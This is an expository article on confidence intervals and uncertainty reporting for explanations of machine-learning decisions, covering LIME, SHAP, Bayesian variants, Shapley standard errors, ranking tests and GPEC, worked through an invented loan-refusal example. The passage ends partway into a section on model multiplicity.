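# Confidence estimates and uncertainty reporting for explanations of AI decisions

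## What it means to report confidence in an explanation

Explainable AI tries to give people reasons for the output of machine learning models that are too complicated to read. Many of its methods are post hoc, meaning they compute an explanation after the model is finished, often for one decision at a time. These explanations are estimates and can be wrong. Researchers are increasingly studying whether an explanation method can also report how reliable its explanations are, much as an opinion poll comes with a margin of error.

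In an invented example, a lender's model scores loan applicants from 0 to 1. The average score is 0.60, and the lender accepts anyone who scores at least 0.50. One applicant scores 0.42, so the lender turns her down and runs an explanation method, which attributes -0.10 to her income, -0.09 to her length of employment, -0.04 to her debt and +0.05 to the age of her account. The lender tells her that income counted most against her, but the attributions for income and length of employment differ by only 0.01. If a second run of the method on the same application gave -0.08 for income and -0.11 for length of employment, the lender would name length of employment instead, and she might sensibly stay in her job rather than look for a better-paid one.

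Reporting confidence in an explanation means stating how sure the lender can be of the reason it gave. This matters most where the law requires reasons. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) concluded that current methods do not fully meet European legal requirements, especially on correctness and confidence estimates.

### Attributions and counterfactuals

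A feature attribution gives each input feature a number that represents how much it contributed to one decision (a local attribution) or to the model's overall behaviour (a global attribution). Two methods dominate research on local attributions.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It rests on the idea that a complicated model may behave almost linearly close to one input. LIME makes many randomly altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, gives more weight to the copies that resemble the original, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results. In symbols, for a model $f$ and an applicant $x$, LIME looks for

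$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is a simplified version of it that records which features are present, $D$ is a distance, $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of features. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. The sum runs over a random sample, and someone has to choose $\sigma$.

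The other method takes a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a total among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to model features under the name SHAP. The attribution for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

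where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's average output over people who share the applicant's values for the features in $S$. The bracket measures how far that average moves once feature $i$ joins the set. As Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering, so the Shapley value is the average move over all orderings.

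Order matters because features interact. If people with this applicant's income score 0.47 on average, adding income first moves the figure from 0.60 to 0.47, a contribution of -0.13. If people who match her on everything except income average 0.49, income contributes only -0.07 when added last. Four features can be added in 24 orders, and in this example income's contribution averages -0.10 across them.

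Lundberg and Lee call the resulting bookkeeping property local accuracy: the attributions account exactly for the distance between the average output and this one.

$$0.60-0.10-0.09-0.04+0.05=0.42$$

LIME's coefficients don't have to add up in this way. Lundberg and Lee showed that the same kind of regression returns Shapley values if the weights are chosen differently, a version they called KernelSHAP. An exact calculation has to cover every subset of features, which means 16 subsets for the loan model and more than a billion for a model with thirty features. TreeSHAP is an exact shortcut for models built from decision trees. Otherwise, software samples some of the subsets or orderings and estimates the rest.

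A method's target quantity is the exact value it estimates. For SHAP, this is the full sum over all subsets of features. For LIME, it is the coefficient that the regression would converge to with unlimited altered copies of the input. These are different quantities, so LIME and SHAP can both estimate their targets exactly and still disagree.

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have produced a different decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with £45,000. Their procedure searches for the input closest to the real one that reaches the desired score. The search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, so they run it from several random starting points and keep the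 best result.

An attribution is not necessarily the amount by which a model's score would change if the feature changed. Income has an attribution of -0.10 for the applicant. If that were the amount her score would change, an ordinary income would have raised it to 0.52, above the threshold. But people who match her on everything except income average 0.49, so an income typical of someone in her position may not be enough. Sarpong and Commey note that applied papers have read attributions this way, and that no standard attribution method supports doing so without strong extra assumptions.

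### Confidence in the prediction, confidence in the explanation

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews how researchers evaluate explanations and proposes twelve properties that a good explanation should have. Later work, including the legal analysis by Fresz and colleagues, uses this list as a shared vocabulary.

| Group | Property | What it concerns |
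|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Whether the explanation matches what the model computes (also called faithfulness) |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers |
| Content | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Content | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | Whether it separates this outcome from other possible ones |
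| Content | Covariate complexity | Whether people can understand the features it uses |
| Presentation | Compactness | Its size |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format and organisation |
| Presentation | Confidence | Whether it carries probability information, and how accurate that is |
| User | Context | Its relevance to the user's needs |
| User | Coherence | Its fit with prior knowledge and beliefs |
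| User | Controllability | Whether the user can interact with it or correct it |

In this list, confidence can measure either how certain the model's prediction is or how likely the explanation is to be true. In the loan case, prediction uncertainty is doubt about whether people with this applicant's record repay as rarely as the score of 0.42 implies. Explanation uncertainty is doubt about the -0.10. If the lender's letter ended with "confidence: 90%", the applicant wouldn't know which of the two the lender meant.

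The accuracy of an explanation need not match the accuracy of the forecast it explains. If the lender used a linear model with independent features, each attribution would equal the feature's weight times the applicant's distance from the feature's average, as Lundberg and Lee derive. With the weights and averages, the lender could compute the attributions without sampling error, even if the model forecast repayment badly. A complex model, on the other hand, might forecast repayment very well while the lender's quick estimate of its attributions stayed rough.

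Researchers also divide uncertainty by whether anyone can reduce it. *Uncertainty in XAI* (2024), a review, uses the standard terms "epistemic" for uncertainty that shrinks with more information and "aleatoric" for uncertainty from noise that no amount of data removes. For example, two borrowers with identical files may behave differently because one falls ill. Such noise directly limits how accurate the prediction can be, but it affects the explanation only indirectly, through the data used to build the model. Once the lender has fixed the model, the applicant and the comparison group, the Shapley value is a definite number.

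For years, explanation methods reported attributions as single numbers. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise". They also suggested estimating how faithful each explanation was and showing users the estimate, but left this to future work. Work on uncertainty in the attributions themselves began around 2019. Nauta and colleagues examined 361 papers from 2014 to 2020 and found only two that explicitly evaluated the confidence information they supplied. The literature has grown quickly since. In *Concerning Uncertainty*, Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2026) surveyed 46 papers that build uncertainty into explanations, of which seven date from 2022 or earlier and 28 from 2024 or 2025. They also found that definitions remain loose and that some papers treat any variance as uncertainty.

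### Where the uncertainty comes from

Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, write an explanation as a function $e_\theta(x,f)$ of the case $x$, the model $f$ and the explanation method's settings $\theta$. Changing any of these can change the explanation, and revealing each source of variation requires a different kind of repetition.

Random sampling inside the method is the easiest source of uncertainty to observe. The lender keeps the model, the application and the settings the same and runs the method again with new random draws. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) did this with LIME in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*. They built artificial data with eight features and split it into six regions, with a different set of three features deciding the outcome in each. They then trained a model on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one case per region,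 and the three features it picked changed from run to run. On real data, the amount of variation depended on the case. LIME chose the same three words every time for one newsgroup message, and its choices hardly changed over 50 runs on a model imitating a criminal risk score. Counterfactual searches that start from random points also vary between runs. More computing reduces this kind of uncertainty. For Shapley estimates based on random orderings, using four times as many orderings halves the typical error.

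A method's settings cause variation that extra sampling doesn't remove. The lender has to recompute the explanation under each setting that a reasonable analyst might have chosen to see this variation. In some regions of their artificial data, Zhang and colleagues found that LIME favoured the features that divided the data as a whole over those that mattered locally. When they cut the sampling width to a tenth for one region, LIME recovered the three local features. Rerunning LIME at the original width would not have exposed the problem, because repeated runs only test whether results are consistent under the same settings.

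An important setting for Shapley values is the reference, the point the input is compared with. Sarpong and Commey work through the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). Each feature gets ½ when the reference is (0, 0), but the first gets 0 and the second gets 1 when it is (1, 0). Both results are correct because they explain the change from different starting points. If the lender compared its applicant with an average accepted applicant who scored 0.70, the attributions would have to add up to -0.28 instead of -0.18.

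A counterfactual explanation depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues looked for the changes that would give a law student with a grade average of 3.1 and an entrance test score of 39.0 an average predicted result. Plain squared distance produced a grade average of 1.5 and a test score of 38.4. The distance they recommend, which scales each feature by its typical spread, kept the grade average at 3.1 and lowered the test score to 34.0. For another student, plain squared distance produced an impossible grade average of -1.6.

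The training data are a further source of variation, since the lender could have trained its model on a different set of past borrowers. Measuring this effect requires drawing a new set, or resampling the old one, then retraining the model and explaining the same application again. This takes far more work than rerunning LIME. The reasons for the refusal lie only in the model that refused the applicant. Variation across retrained models can instead help show whether "income" reflects a stable pattern among borrowers, or whether it would still be a reason after the lender's next update.

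Even with the same data, the lender could have chosen another type of model or another random starting point for training. Many of the resulting models would have been about equally accurate but differed on individual cases, which researchers call model multiplicity. The lender can see this by training many such models, keeping those with similar accuracy and comparing their explanations of the same application. Chiaburu and colleagues approximate this with less computation by changing the weights of one trained network by small random amounts and seeing how the explanation changes. That is a reasonable first step, but it covers only models close to the original, and their experiments varied only the weights of the last layer.

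Finally, the lender can test how much the choice of explanation method matters by running LIME, SHAP and others on the same model and application. Sarpong and Commey report one such comparison, by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between methods was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading this as error, since many of the methods estimate different quantities. Before calling a difference between two methods real disagreement, they would check that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, compare their references and their treatment of absent features, and measure each method's sampling error against a longer run.

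### Intervals, coverage and conformal prediction

This uncertainty is usually reported as an interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions, gives intervals containing the target quantity 95% of the time. Suppose the lender estimates the income attribution from random orderings and gets -0.10 with a standard error of 0.02. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about -0.14 to -0.06, so income very probably counted against the applicant.

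It may not have counted *most*, though. If a separate run gives length of employment -0.09 with the same standard error, the gap between them is -0.01 with a standard error of about 0.028. The interval for the gap runs from roughly -0.065 to +0.045, with zero well inside it. If the gap really is -0.01, the lender would need about 31 times as many orderings to exclude zero. Even then, the lender wouldn't know what another reference or a retrained model would show, because only the sampling was repeated.

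A credible interval looks like a confidence interval but has a different meaning. It comes from Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior assumption about which values are plausible and updates it with evidence. A 95% credible interval contains the target quantity with 95% probability, *given* that prior and the assumed form of the noise. Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP report these intervals. If the assumptions are poor, a 95% interval may contain the target far less than 95% of the time.

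Coverage, the share of a method's intervals that contain the target quantity, is a check on the method's stated confidence. If a lender knew the exact Shapley values for 1,000 applicants, about 950 of the method's 95% intervals should contain them. If only 800 did, the intervals would be too narrow and the stated confidence too high. Width matters too, because an interval from -1 to +1 would contain every attribution in the lender's loan model but would be too wide to be useful.

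Conformal prediction builds intervals with a coverage guarantee, without assuming any particular shape for the errors. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, sets aside some cases not used to build the estimator and measures the estimator's error on each. With $n$ such calibration cases and a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest error, where $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. The interval is the estimate for a new case plus or minus that threshold.

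Suppose the lender has computed exact income attributions for nine past applicants, and its quick estimates missed them by 0.004, 0.007, 0.009, 0.012, 0.015, 0.018, 0.021, 0.026 and 0.040. For 80% coverage, $k$ is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 0.026. The new applicant's interval is therefore her quick estimate plus or minus 0.026, which runs from -0.126 to -0.074. If she is exchangeable with the nine, meaning that the order of the ten cases carries no information, her error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it falls among the lowest eight at least 80% of the time. For 90% coverage, the threshold rises to 0.040. For 95%, the lender would need at least 19 past cases to get a finite interval.

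The guarantee holds only on average across applicants, so the intervals may nearly always contain the right value for ordinary files and often miss it for unusual ones. It no longer holds if new applicants differ systematically from the calibration group. The method also needs known errors for the calibration cases. When lenders apply it to predictions, they learn the errors by seeing whether borrowers repay. No later event reveals the right value of an attribution, so someone has to compute the target quantity for every calibration case. This is easy with four features but infeasible with thirty, except in special cases such as decision trees.

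## Mathematical methods for a fixed model: sampling error in LIME and SHAP

Lenders usually can't compute exact attributions to calibrate against, so most methods estimate an attribution's error from the random draws used to compute it. These methods estimate only how much the -0.10 for income would change if the lender ran LIME or SHAP again with the same model and settings.

Zhang and colleagues identified a third source of uncertainty in LIME, besides random sampling and the choice of settings. Its explanations can make the same model look sensible on one case and arbitrary on another. They used LIME to explain how a classifier that was 92% accurate labeled two newsgroup messages. For one message LIME selected informative words such as "crypto", but for the other it selected mostly uninformative ones. The methods below estimate the sampling error without rerunning the explanation.

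### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, get an interval from a single run by turning LIME's regression into a Bayesian one. They call the altered copies perturbations and write the model's output for each perturbation $z$ as

$$f(z)=\phi^{\top}z+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

Here $\phi$ holds the attributions, $z$ marks with ones and zeros which of the applicant's features the copy keeps, and $\epsilon$ is the gap between the linear explanation and the model. Dividing the variance by the proximity $\pi_x(z)$ means that the explanation must fit close copies better than distant ones. The gap $\epsilon$ is the part of the model's behaviour that a linear function can't capture. It looks random only because the copies are random, since the lender's model always gives the same output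 for the same copy.

The Bayesian version also needs prior assumptions about the attributions and the size of the misfit:

$$\phi\mid\sigma^2\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),\qquad \sigma^2\sim\text{Inv-}\chi^2(n_0,\sigma_0^2)$$

Under the first prior, attributions near zero are more plausible than large ones. In the second, $\sigma_0^2$ is a guess at the misfit and $n_0$ is the weight of that guess, measured in observations. Slack and colleagues set both to one millionth, so the estimate of the misfit depends almost entirely on the data.

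Now let $Z$ be the table of all $N$ perturbations, $Y$ the model's outputs and $\Pi$ a diagonal matrix of the proximities. Multiplying the likelihood by the first prior puts a sum of squares in the exponent, and completing the square separates the part that depends on $\phi$:

$$(Y-Z\phi)^{\top}\Pi(Y-Z\phi)+\phi^{\top}\phi=(\phi-\hat\phi)^{\top}V^{-1}(\phi-\hat\phi)+Ns^2$$

$$V=(Z^{\top}\Pi Z+I)^{-1},\qquad \hat\phi=VZ^{\top}\Pi Y$$

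For a given $\sigma^2$, the attributions therefore have a normal posterior with mean $\hat\phi$ and variance $\sigma^2V$. The residual error $s^2$ measures how badly the line fits. Averaging over the plausible values of $\sigma^2$ gives a Student's t distribution, which has slightly heavier tails than the normal and determines the credible interval.

The posterior mean $\hat\phi$ has the same formula that Slack and colleagues give for ordinary LIME and KernelSHAP, so the lender's attributions stay the same and gain an interval. The identity matrix $I$ pulls the attributions slightly towards zero. If income were the only feature, and 50 copies that kept the applicant's income, each with weight 1, scored 0.10 below average, the estimate would be -5/51, or -0.098, instead of -0.10. With 500 such copies it would be -0.0998.

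BayesSHAP uses the same equations with KernelSHAP's weights in place of LIME's proximity. For $d$ features, a perturbation that keeps $|z|$ of them gets the weight

$$\pi_x(z)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

In the loan model, a copy that keeps one or three of the four features has a weight of 0.25, and a copy that keeps two has a weight of 0.125.

The framework also reports the error term separately. The posterior distribution of $\epsilon$ is centred on zero, and it is tall and narrow if the line fits well. Slack and colleagues use its height at zero as a score for the quality of the explanation. The score is a probability density, which can exceed 1, so the lender shouldn't print it as a percentage.

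Having both numbers matters because they behave differently as the sample grows. Slack and colleagues prove that with unlimited perturbations, the interval around each attribution shrinks to zero, while the error term converges to the squared bias of the linear fit. A lender with a very curved model could get an extremely precise slope for a line that describes the model badly, and only the error term would show the poor fit.

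### How well the intervals performed

Slack and colleagues tested whether the 95% intervals had 95% coverage. They ran each method with 100 perturbations and compared the intervals with the true attributions, as estimated by the same method with 10,000 perturbations. They used COMPAS (records of 6,172 criminal defendants), German Credit (1,000 loan applications), ImageNet photographs and MNIST handwritten digits.

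| Data | BayesLIME coverage | BayesSHAP coverage |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 95.5% | 87.9% |
| German Credit | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet, four classes | 91.4–94.8% | 89.2–94.6% |
| MNIST, seven digits | 95.2–97.2% | 90.1–98.4% |

They describe both methods as well calibrated. That seems fair for BayesLIME, but less so for BayesSHAP on the two datasets of personal records, which most resemble the lender's data. BayesSHAP's intervals missed 12.1% of the values for COMPAS and 10.4% for German Credit, both more than twice the intended 5%.

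This test treats the result of a longer run of the same method as the true value. If LIME samples too wide a neighbourhood, the run with 10,000 perturbations does too, and an interval around the wrong quantity still counts as a success. The test is a good check on sampling error, which the intervals measure, but not on whether the attributions are faithful to the model.

Slack and colleagues checked BayesLIME's estimates against known coefficients in one experiment. They built a function of two variables with a different linear formula in each quadrant, and found that the estimates were closer to the known coefficients when BayesLIME's intervals were narrower. This is encouraging, although a piecewise linear function suits a linear method unusually well.

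Informative priors can also make coverage too low or too high. For the digit 4, coverage was 95.7% with priors that had almost no weight. It fell to 72.2% with a prior that assumed a tiny misfit and had the weight of 100 observations. Equally strong priors for a large misfit made the intervals too wide and raised coverage to 100%. A lender has little reason to use an informative prior here, since it rarely knows in advance how curved its model is near one applicant.

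A further experiment measured stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The Bayesian methods were 53% more stable than LIME and SHAP on average, though BayesSHAP showed no significant gain on German Credit. Since the Bayesian estimate equals the ordinary one for the same perturbations, the gain probably came from focused sampling, the procedure Slack and colleagues used to choose perturbations. It generates a batch of candidates, calculates how uncertain the current explanation's prediction of the model's output is for each, and favours the most uncertain ones when querying the model. On ImageNet photographs of French bulldogs, focused sampling needed about 300 queries to come within a set distance of the explanation computed from 10,000 perturbations, while random sampling needed more than 450.

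Slack and colleagues also ran a study with 31 students and researchers with a background in computer science. For each of 15 digits, they generated explanations with various numbers of perturbations and kept the best one according to either LIME's usual fidelity score or BayesLIME's error term. They then hid the parts of the image that the explanation ranked as most important and asked people to name the digit, because they expected that hiding the right parts would cause more mistakes. People were wrong 30.7% of the time with BayesLIME and 25.7% with LIME.

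This is modest evidence that the error term identifies better explanations. With the reported standard errors of 0.003, the two rates would be about twelve standard errors apart, which is hard to reconcile with the p-value of 0.028. The study also can't show whether intervals help people, because nobody in it saw one.

### How many more perturbations to run

An interval also lets the lender predict how much more computing it needs. After $S$ initial perturbations, Slack and colleagues estimate the number of further ones as

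$$G=\frac{4s_S^2}{\bar\pi_S\,\bigl[W/\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\bigr]^2}-S$$

where $s_S^2$ is the misfit so far, $\bar\pi_S$ is the average proximity, $\alpha$ is the confidence level and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is 1.96 for 95%. The 4 appears because each feature is present in a random half of the perturbations. A variable that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has a variance of ¼, and the variance of a regression slope is inversely proportional to the variance of its input.

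Suppose the lender has run 100 perturbations and found a misfit of 0.01 and an average proximity of 0.4. The variance of an attribution is then about 4 × 0.01 / (0.4 × 100) = 0.001, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.032. To get within 0.02 of the target in either direction, the lender sets $W$ to 0.02. The standard deviation must then fall to 0.02/1.96 = 0.0102. Reaching that takes about 960 perturbations in total, or 860 more.

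Slack and colleagues describe $W$ as the width of the interval, but dividing it by 1.96 gives a standard deviation only if $W$ is half the width. A lender that wanted a *total* width of 0.02 would have to enter 0.01, and would need about 3,740 further perturbations instead of 860.

The forecast assumes that the misfit stays about the same as the sample grows. When Slack and colleagues tested it on images of the digit 4, starting from 200 perturbations, the resulting intervals were close to the requested widths. The number of further perturbations needed varied widely between images, from about 200 to 5,000 for the loosest setting and up to 20,000 for tighter ones. A single default number of perturbations will therefore be more than necessary for some applicants and too few for others.

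### Standard errors for Shapley values

Shapley estimates have a second source of sampling error besides the random orderings. The formula needs the model's average output when some features are missing, and software usually estimates this by keeping the applicant's known values and filling in the missing ones from a sample of other people. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, showed how to include this error in the confidence interval.

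Filling in values this way changes the target quantity slightly. The original definition of SHAP averages only over people who share the applicant's known values, which can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. In one of Merrick and Taly's examples, a model recommends movers for a job only because they are men, but being a man is correlated with being a good lifter in the data. The original definition attributes 0.05 to each feature, while filling in the missing values from other people attributes 0.10 to being a man and nothing to lifting.

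Merrick and Taly proved that, with the second approach, the overall attribution is the average of the attributions obtained by comparing the applicant with one reference person at a time. This makes the interval an ordinary one for an average:

$$\bar\phi\pm\frac{1.96\times \mathrm{SD}}{\sqrt N}$$

where SD is the standard deviation of the attribution across $N$ randomly chosen references. If income's attribution varied with a standard deviation of 0.20 across 100 reference applicants, its standard error would be 0.02. Drawing a fresh random ordering for each reference makes the same interval cover both sources of sampling error.

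They applied this to a model that predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a particular hour. With 100 references, the time of day had an attribution of -10, with an interval from -36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. The first estimate probably had the wrong sign, and a user who saw only the -10 would have had no way to tell.

A narrow interval around an average attribution can also hide wide variation among the individual values. The time of day had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons, but its positive and negative values cancelled, leaving a mean of about 3. Merrick and Taly therefore recommend looking at the spread before relying on the mean.

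The interval also does not account for the choice of reference group. In a Lending Club model of loan defaults, income had an attribution of 0.00 when Merrick and Taly compared a rejected borrower with all applicants and 0.02 when they compared the borrower with accepted applicants only. Both attributions had 95% intervals extending less than 0.001 either way.

KernelSHAP needs a different calculation. It estimates all the attributions together in one regression, so the lender has no separate average for income whose spread it could measure. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, traced the difficulty to two quantities that the regression estimates from the same random subsets:

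$$A=\mathbb E[zz^{\top}],\qquad b=\mathbb E\bigl[z\,(v(z)-v(0))\bigr]$$

The matrix $A$ depends only on how KernelSHAP draws its subsets, so software can calculate it exactly. The estimate is then a linear function of the sample average that estimates $b$. The central limit theorem gives the estimate's covariance as $C\Sigma C^{\top}/n$, where $n$ is the number of subsets, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of $z\,v(z)$ and $C$ is a known matrix.

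This version is unbiased and simple to analyze, but it is very inefficient. On German Credit it needed about 1,270 times as many samples as ordinary KernelSHAP to reach the same accuracy. Covert and Lee found that the ordinary version had negligible bias, so they recommend keeping it and approximating its variance. The software splits the run into batches of $m$ subsets, computes the attributions for each batch, and multiplies their variance across batches by $m/n$. This assumes that the variance falls in proportion to $1/n$, which they observed in experiments but did not prove. They also made KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average by pairing each subset with its complement.

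The software can use the standard error to decide when to stop sampling. Covert and Lee suggest stopping once the largest standard error is below 1% of the distance between the highest and lowest attributions. In the loan case, the attributions range from -0.10 to +0.05, a distance of 0.15, so the standard error would have to fall from 0.02 to 0.0015. That would take about 178 times as many samples.

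The variance estimate can itself be wrong. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, tried the batch approach with 1,000 subsets in 20 groups and sometimes got very inaccurate variances. More groups might help, but each has to be large enough for its regression to have a solution. Two alternatives, resampling the subsets already drawn and applying the usual least-squares variance formula, gave estimates that agreed closely.

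Their main contribution is a way to reduce the error. They approximate the lender's model near the applicant with a simpler function whose Shapley values they can calculate directly, then run the sampler on both with the same random subsets. If the sampler overshoots on the simple function, it has probably overshot on the real model too, so they correct for it:

$$\hat\phi^{\text{corrected}}=\hat\phi^{\text{model}}-c\,\bigl(\hat\phi^{\text{simple}}-\phi^{\text{simple}}\bigr)$$

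With the best choice of $c$, this multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two estimates. The variance fell by as much as 90% in some of their experiments. A 90% reduction would lower the lender's standard error from 0.02 to about 0.006, with little extra computation.

### Whether a ranking is settled

The applicant mostly cares which reason comes first. If the true attributions are -0.10 for income and -0.09 for length of employment, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.02 each, length of employment would rank first in about 36% of runs.

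Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether the leading feature really belongs in first place. The lender chooses which feature to test by looking at the estimates, and a feature that comes first has often had some luck. The test allows for this by taking the win as given. Write the contributions against the applicant as positive numbers, so that income has $x_1=0.10$, length of employment 0.09, debt 0.04 and account age -0.05. When all the standard errors equal $\sigma$, the p-value for income against a rival $j$ is

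$$p_{1j}=\frac{1-\Phi\!\left(\dfrac{x_1-\bar\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt2}\right)}{1-\Phi\!\left(\dfrac{\bar\eta-\bar\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt2}\right)}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\bar\mu$ is the midpoint between the two estimates, and $\bar\eta$ is either that midpoint or the highest of the remaining features, whichever is larger. The lender can call income the top reason at the 5% level only if the p-value is at most 0.05 against every rival.

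When income is compared with length of employment, the midpoint is 0.095 and $\sigma/\sqrt2$ is 0.0141. The numerator is $1-\Phi(0.354)=0.362$ and the denominator is 0.5, so the p-value is 0.72. The lender therefore has no statistical basis for ranking income above length of employment.

Like the interval for the gap, Goldwasser and Hooker's sample-size formula gives a requirement of about 31 times as many orderings, or 3,070 for each of the two features if the standard errors of 0.02 came from 100. The same approach can test the weaker claim that a *set* of features belongs at the top, without settling the order inside it, and this takes far fewer orderings. With 400 orderings per feature and unchanged estimates, the lender could confirm at the 5% level that income and length of employment were the two features that counted most against the applicant, so a letter naming both would be easier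 to defend than a letter naming one.

Goldwasser and Hooker checked these tests on neural networks trained on five datasets, with 30 cases from each and 50 runs per case. The share of runs with a wrongly verified ranking never exceeded the permitted error rate. They treated the most common ranking across runs as the correct one, so the correct answer came from the method itself, as in the BayesLIME test.

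For more than a quarter of the applicants in the German Credit dataset, even the top feature couldn't be verified at the 5% level, and for the median applicant only one rank could be verified. Lenders that list several reasons in order would often report an order that the sampling doesn't support.

The tests assume that the errors of different attributions are independent. This holds when the sampler draws separate subsets for each feature, but not for KernelSHAP, where the features share a sample. Goldwasser and Hooker found that the tests still stayed within their stated error rates for KernelSHAP. With Merrick and Taly's method, a lender could avoid the assumption by calculating the difference between the attributions for income and length of employment for each reference person, then taking the standard error of those differences.

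Repeating the test with more samples until it succeeds produces too many false successes. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two remedies. SPRT-SHAP uses a stricter test that remains valid however often the lender looks at the results, but it almost never verified a full ranking of five features within the computing limit. StableSHAP discards the samples for any two features it can't separate and draws a new, larger set for those two. In one example, it used only the initial 100 samples for a feature that was clearly in first place and drew more for features that were close together.

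### Adding the shape of the decision boundary

Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, argue that users should know about the shape of the model's decision boundary as well as the sampling error. If the boundary between acceptance and refusal is very jagged near an applicant, someone with an almost identical file may get quite different reasons, even when both explanations are exact. Their method, GPEC, adds the uncertainty from a jagged boundary to the sampling error.

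GPEC first finds points on the decision boundary, which in the loan case are imaginary applicants who score exactly 0.50. It then measures the distance between these points along the boundary. This is the straight-line distance if the boundary is straight, but longer if it winds. Two applicants count as similar if the boundary points near one are a short distance along the boundary from those near the other. Hill and colleagues proved that bending a boundary made of straight pieces always lowers this similarity.

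These similarities go into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value at a new point from values at similar points. The uncertainty for applicant $x^*$ is

$$\mathbb V[x^*]=k(x^*,x^*)-k(X,x^*)^{\top}\bigl[K+\sigma^2I\bigr]^{-1}k(X,x^*)$$

where $k$ is the similarity, $X$ is a set of applicants with known explanations, $K$ holds the similarities among them and $\sigma^2$ is the sampling variance of their explanations. Suppose there is one such applicant and the scale of similarity runs from 0 to 1. With a similarity of 0.9 and no sampling error, the uncertainty is 1 - 0.81 = 0.19. A more jagged boundary that cut the similarity to 0.5 would raise it to 0.75. If the similarity stayed at 0.9 but the known explanation had a sampling variance of 0.1, the uncertainty would be 1 - 0.81/1.1, or 0.26.

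For fixed settings, this formula does not include the attributions, so two explanation methods with the same sampling variance get the same uncertainty even if one attributes the decision to income and the other to debt. The result is better for flagging applicants in difficult regions than for putting a margin of error on the -0.10.

As a German Credit model became simpler under an increasing penalty on complexity, GPEC's average uncertainty fell from 2.67 to 0.25, as intended, while BayesSHAP's barely moved from 0.019. This is not a flaw in BayesSHAP, because sampling error need not fall when a model becomes simpler. Once trained, GPEC was also faster, taking 0.07 seconds for 100 German Credit explanations, compared with 4.86 for BayesSHAP. But it only works for classification, and finding the model's decision boundary takes time and introduces errors.

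### What current software offers

Ordinary software can compute standard errors for Shapley values. The R package *kernelshap* (Mayer and Watson, 2025) implements Covert and Lee's approach with a stopping threshold of 0.5% instead of 1%. When it samples, the *kernelshap* function returns a standard error for every attribution and a flag showing whether the estimates converged. The package's *permshap* function, which uses random orderings, also returns standard errors.

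Python users get less information about sampling error by default. According to release notes from ModelOriented, which hosts the R package, the similar method in Python's shap package has no standard errors and no early stopping. However, SHAP's documentation lists an option for error bounds in that method, which users must turn on. SHAP's explanation object also has optional fields for a standard deviation and lower and upper bounds.

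The other methods are mainly available as research code. Goldwasser and Hooker have published code for their ranking tests and variance reduction, and Hill and colleagues have published code for GPEC. Slack and colleagues have a project page for BayesLIME and BayesSHAP.

For the four-feature loan model, the R package would give no standard errors, because by default it calculates Shapley values exactly for up to eight features. But the values are exact only for the chosen reference people. If the lender supplied a large file of applicants and no separate reference group, the package would pick 200 of them at random, and a different 200 could put length of employment ahead of income. To estimate this error, the lender would have to use Merrick and Taly's interval or repeat the calculation with new reference groups.

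## Mathematical methods when the data or the model could have been different

Suppose the lender calculates its Shapley values exactly for a fixed reference group, so they have no sampling error. The income attribution is -0.10. The lender then trains four more models on other samples of its past borrowers, and all five forecast repayment equally well. For the same applicant, the five exact income attributions are -0.10, -0.02, -0.15, +0.01 and -0.09. Their mean is -0.07 and their standard deviation is 0.064. In one of the five models, income counts slightly in her favour.

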